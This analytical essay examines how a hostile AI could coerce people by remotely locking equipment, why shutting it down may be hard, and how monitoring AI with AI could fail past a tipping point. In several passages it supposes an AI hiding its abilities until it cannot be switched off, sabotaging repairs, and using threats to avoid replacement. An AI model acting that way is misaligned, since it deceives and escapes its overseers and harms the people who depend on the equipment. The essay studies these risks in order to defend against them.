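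A threat to lock equipment could be more powerful during a crisis such as a blackout, when people open their emergency stores, than in an ordinary week, when a lock would be a nuisance. Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is already weakened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes small disruptions that wear down resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

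### Why staff might not cut the servers off

The obvious response to a hostile AI system on a company's servers is to disconnect them. After the Viasat attack, staff worked to force the malicious modems offline, and the network was largely stable within hours. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching off works well for a model on known infrastructure, but think it becomes harder when the activity has spread to other systems or when essential services depend on the model. An organisation may then have the legal right and the physical means to disconnect the system, but no workable way to keep operating afterwards.

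The MIRI essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics warned of deaths and tens of millions of dollars in lost production, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute. The essay predicts the same resistance to switching off AI. If adopting AI raised the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200, removing it would look like killing 100 patients a week.

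This argument is persuasive when applied to shutting down all AI, which would need agreement between governments that do not trust each other. Disconnecting one maker's update server is a much smaller decision that one company can make in an afternoon.

If tractors need a licence server to confirm their permission to run every week, staff who unplug the server to stop an attack will disable the tractors within a week, which is what the attacker was threatening to do. A maker could prevent this by letting tractors run for several months without confirmation.

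Cutting off an intruder also does not repair machines that have already received its commands. Viasat's network was fully stable within several days, but by five weeks after the attack the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. A factory reset would have fully restored the old modems, but replacing them was quicker.

### Using AI to unlock machines

AI also helps the people trying to restore equipment. Dragon Sector needed about two months to get the first Polish train moving, and current models are good at the kind of code analysis the work required. In the earlier generator example with slow repairs, if AI cut the search for a bypass from 60 days to six, the loss would fall from 62% to 19% (72 × 6 + 72²/(2 × 2) = 1,728 unit-days).

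No public report seems to describe an AI system restoring a locked machine. AI would also speed up only part of the restoration, because people still have to get the code out of the control computer and visit each machine that no longer accepts remote commands.

A more serious problem is that people may depend on the same AI to repair the equipment. If the model making the threat is also the one technicians use to read firmware, it could refuse to help or suggest a repair that leaves the lock in place. Christiano argues more generally that once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the defences against them must also be automated, and those defences may develop the same tendency to seek influence.

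Mohseni works out a version for AI systems that monitor other AI systems. In his model, aligned systems leave people a share *a* of resources, while misaligned ones leave nothing and so have more with which to grow. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability *q* and take away a fraction *s* of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if *s* × *q* is less than *a*. If the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, *q* falls as misalignment spreads. Starting from a detection rate of *q₀*, there is a tipping point at

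**misaligned share = 1 − a/(s × q₀)**

Suppose aligned systems leave people 20% of resources, and monitors initially catch 80% of misaligned systems and take half the resources of those they catch. The tipping point is then a misaligned share of 1 − 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8), or 50%. Misaligned systems die out below that share and take over above it. If the monitors initially catch only half, the tipping point falls to 20%. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, and the same advice makes sense for repair tools.

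Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, offer a way to do this. The Decoder reports that AISI tested models on hacking skills, including reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. That is a gap of about four months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

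A holder could keep such a model beside the spare control computers, with enough hardware and electricity to run it, so no distant provider could withdraw it. The holder would also need technicians who can judge whether the model's answer is right. Kulveit and colleagues expect such technicians to become scarcer, because companies and workers stop investing in a skill when they expect machines to take it over.

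### What a threat could win

In Mohseni's model, a threat could work without the AI ever carrying it out. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, that is (1 − *d*) times their pre-AI level of well-being, where *d* is the fraction they would lose in a conflict. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power could push them down to that level, unless it needed their work and had to leave them more to keep them doing it.

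A reserve reduces *d*, so people who can quickly restore their equipment have less reason to give in. If the generators in the example were all that people had at stake, *d* would be 0.62 with the slow search and 0.19 with AI help.

People can also threaten an AI system as long as it depends on them. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems run on grid electricity from power plants that people operate, and that people are essential to many stages of making replacement parts. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that people could make plunder unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough for their own subsistence.

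Mohseni gives a condition for when such leverage is enough. An AI that does not care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

**x < 1 − i + c**

where *x* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, *i* is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people, and *c* is the cost that people could impose on it in a conflict, as a fraction of its full output. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that *x* is 0.2. An AI that would keep 30% of its productivity without people, and would lose 10% of its output in a conflict, gives 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If it could keep 95%, the result is 0.15 and no such deal exists. Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that AI systems will become more independent of people as they become more capable.

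A demand also exposes whoever makes it. Sabotage can stay anonymous for a while. Four days after the attack on Viasat, Enercon still did not know the exact cause of the disruption, and more than a month passed before the press reported that US officials attributed the attack to Russia. But an AI that demands more computing power, or a promise not to replace it, more or less identifies itself. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI usually does better by hiding its abilities if people would halt it once they recognised it. It would therefore have little reason to threaten anyone until it was confident that people could no longer switch it off.

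Giving in would not remove the lock either. Mohseni notes that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker side may prefer to fight while it still can. People may accept the risk that the terms will change when the price is low, as American Lease did with Fisker's server and Polish train operators reportedly did when they paid Newag to unlock a train. Neither case shows that a government would give up something important, such as its ability to shut down a dangerous AI system.

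For now, people using AI are more likely to coerce others this way than an AI system is. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, any bargaining would be with whoever controls it. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. A hostile state could use the same tools to attack an equipment maker's update servers, and unlike an AI system, the state could not be switched off after making its demand.
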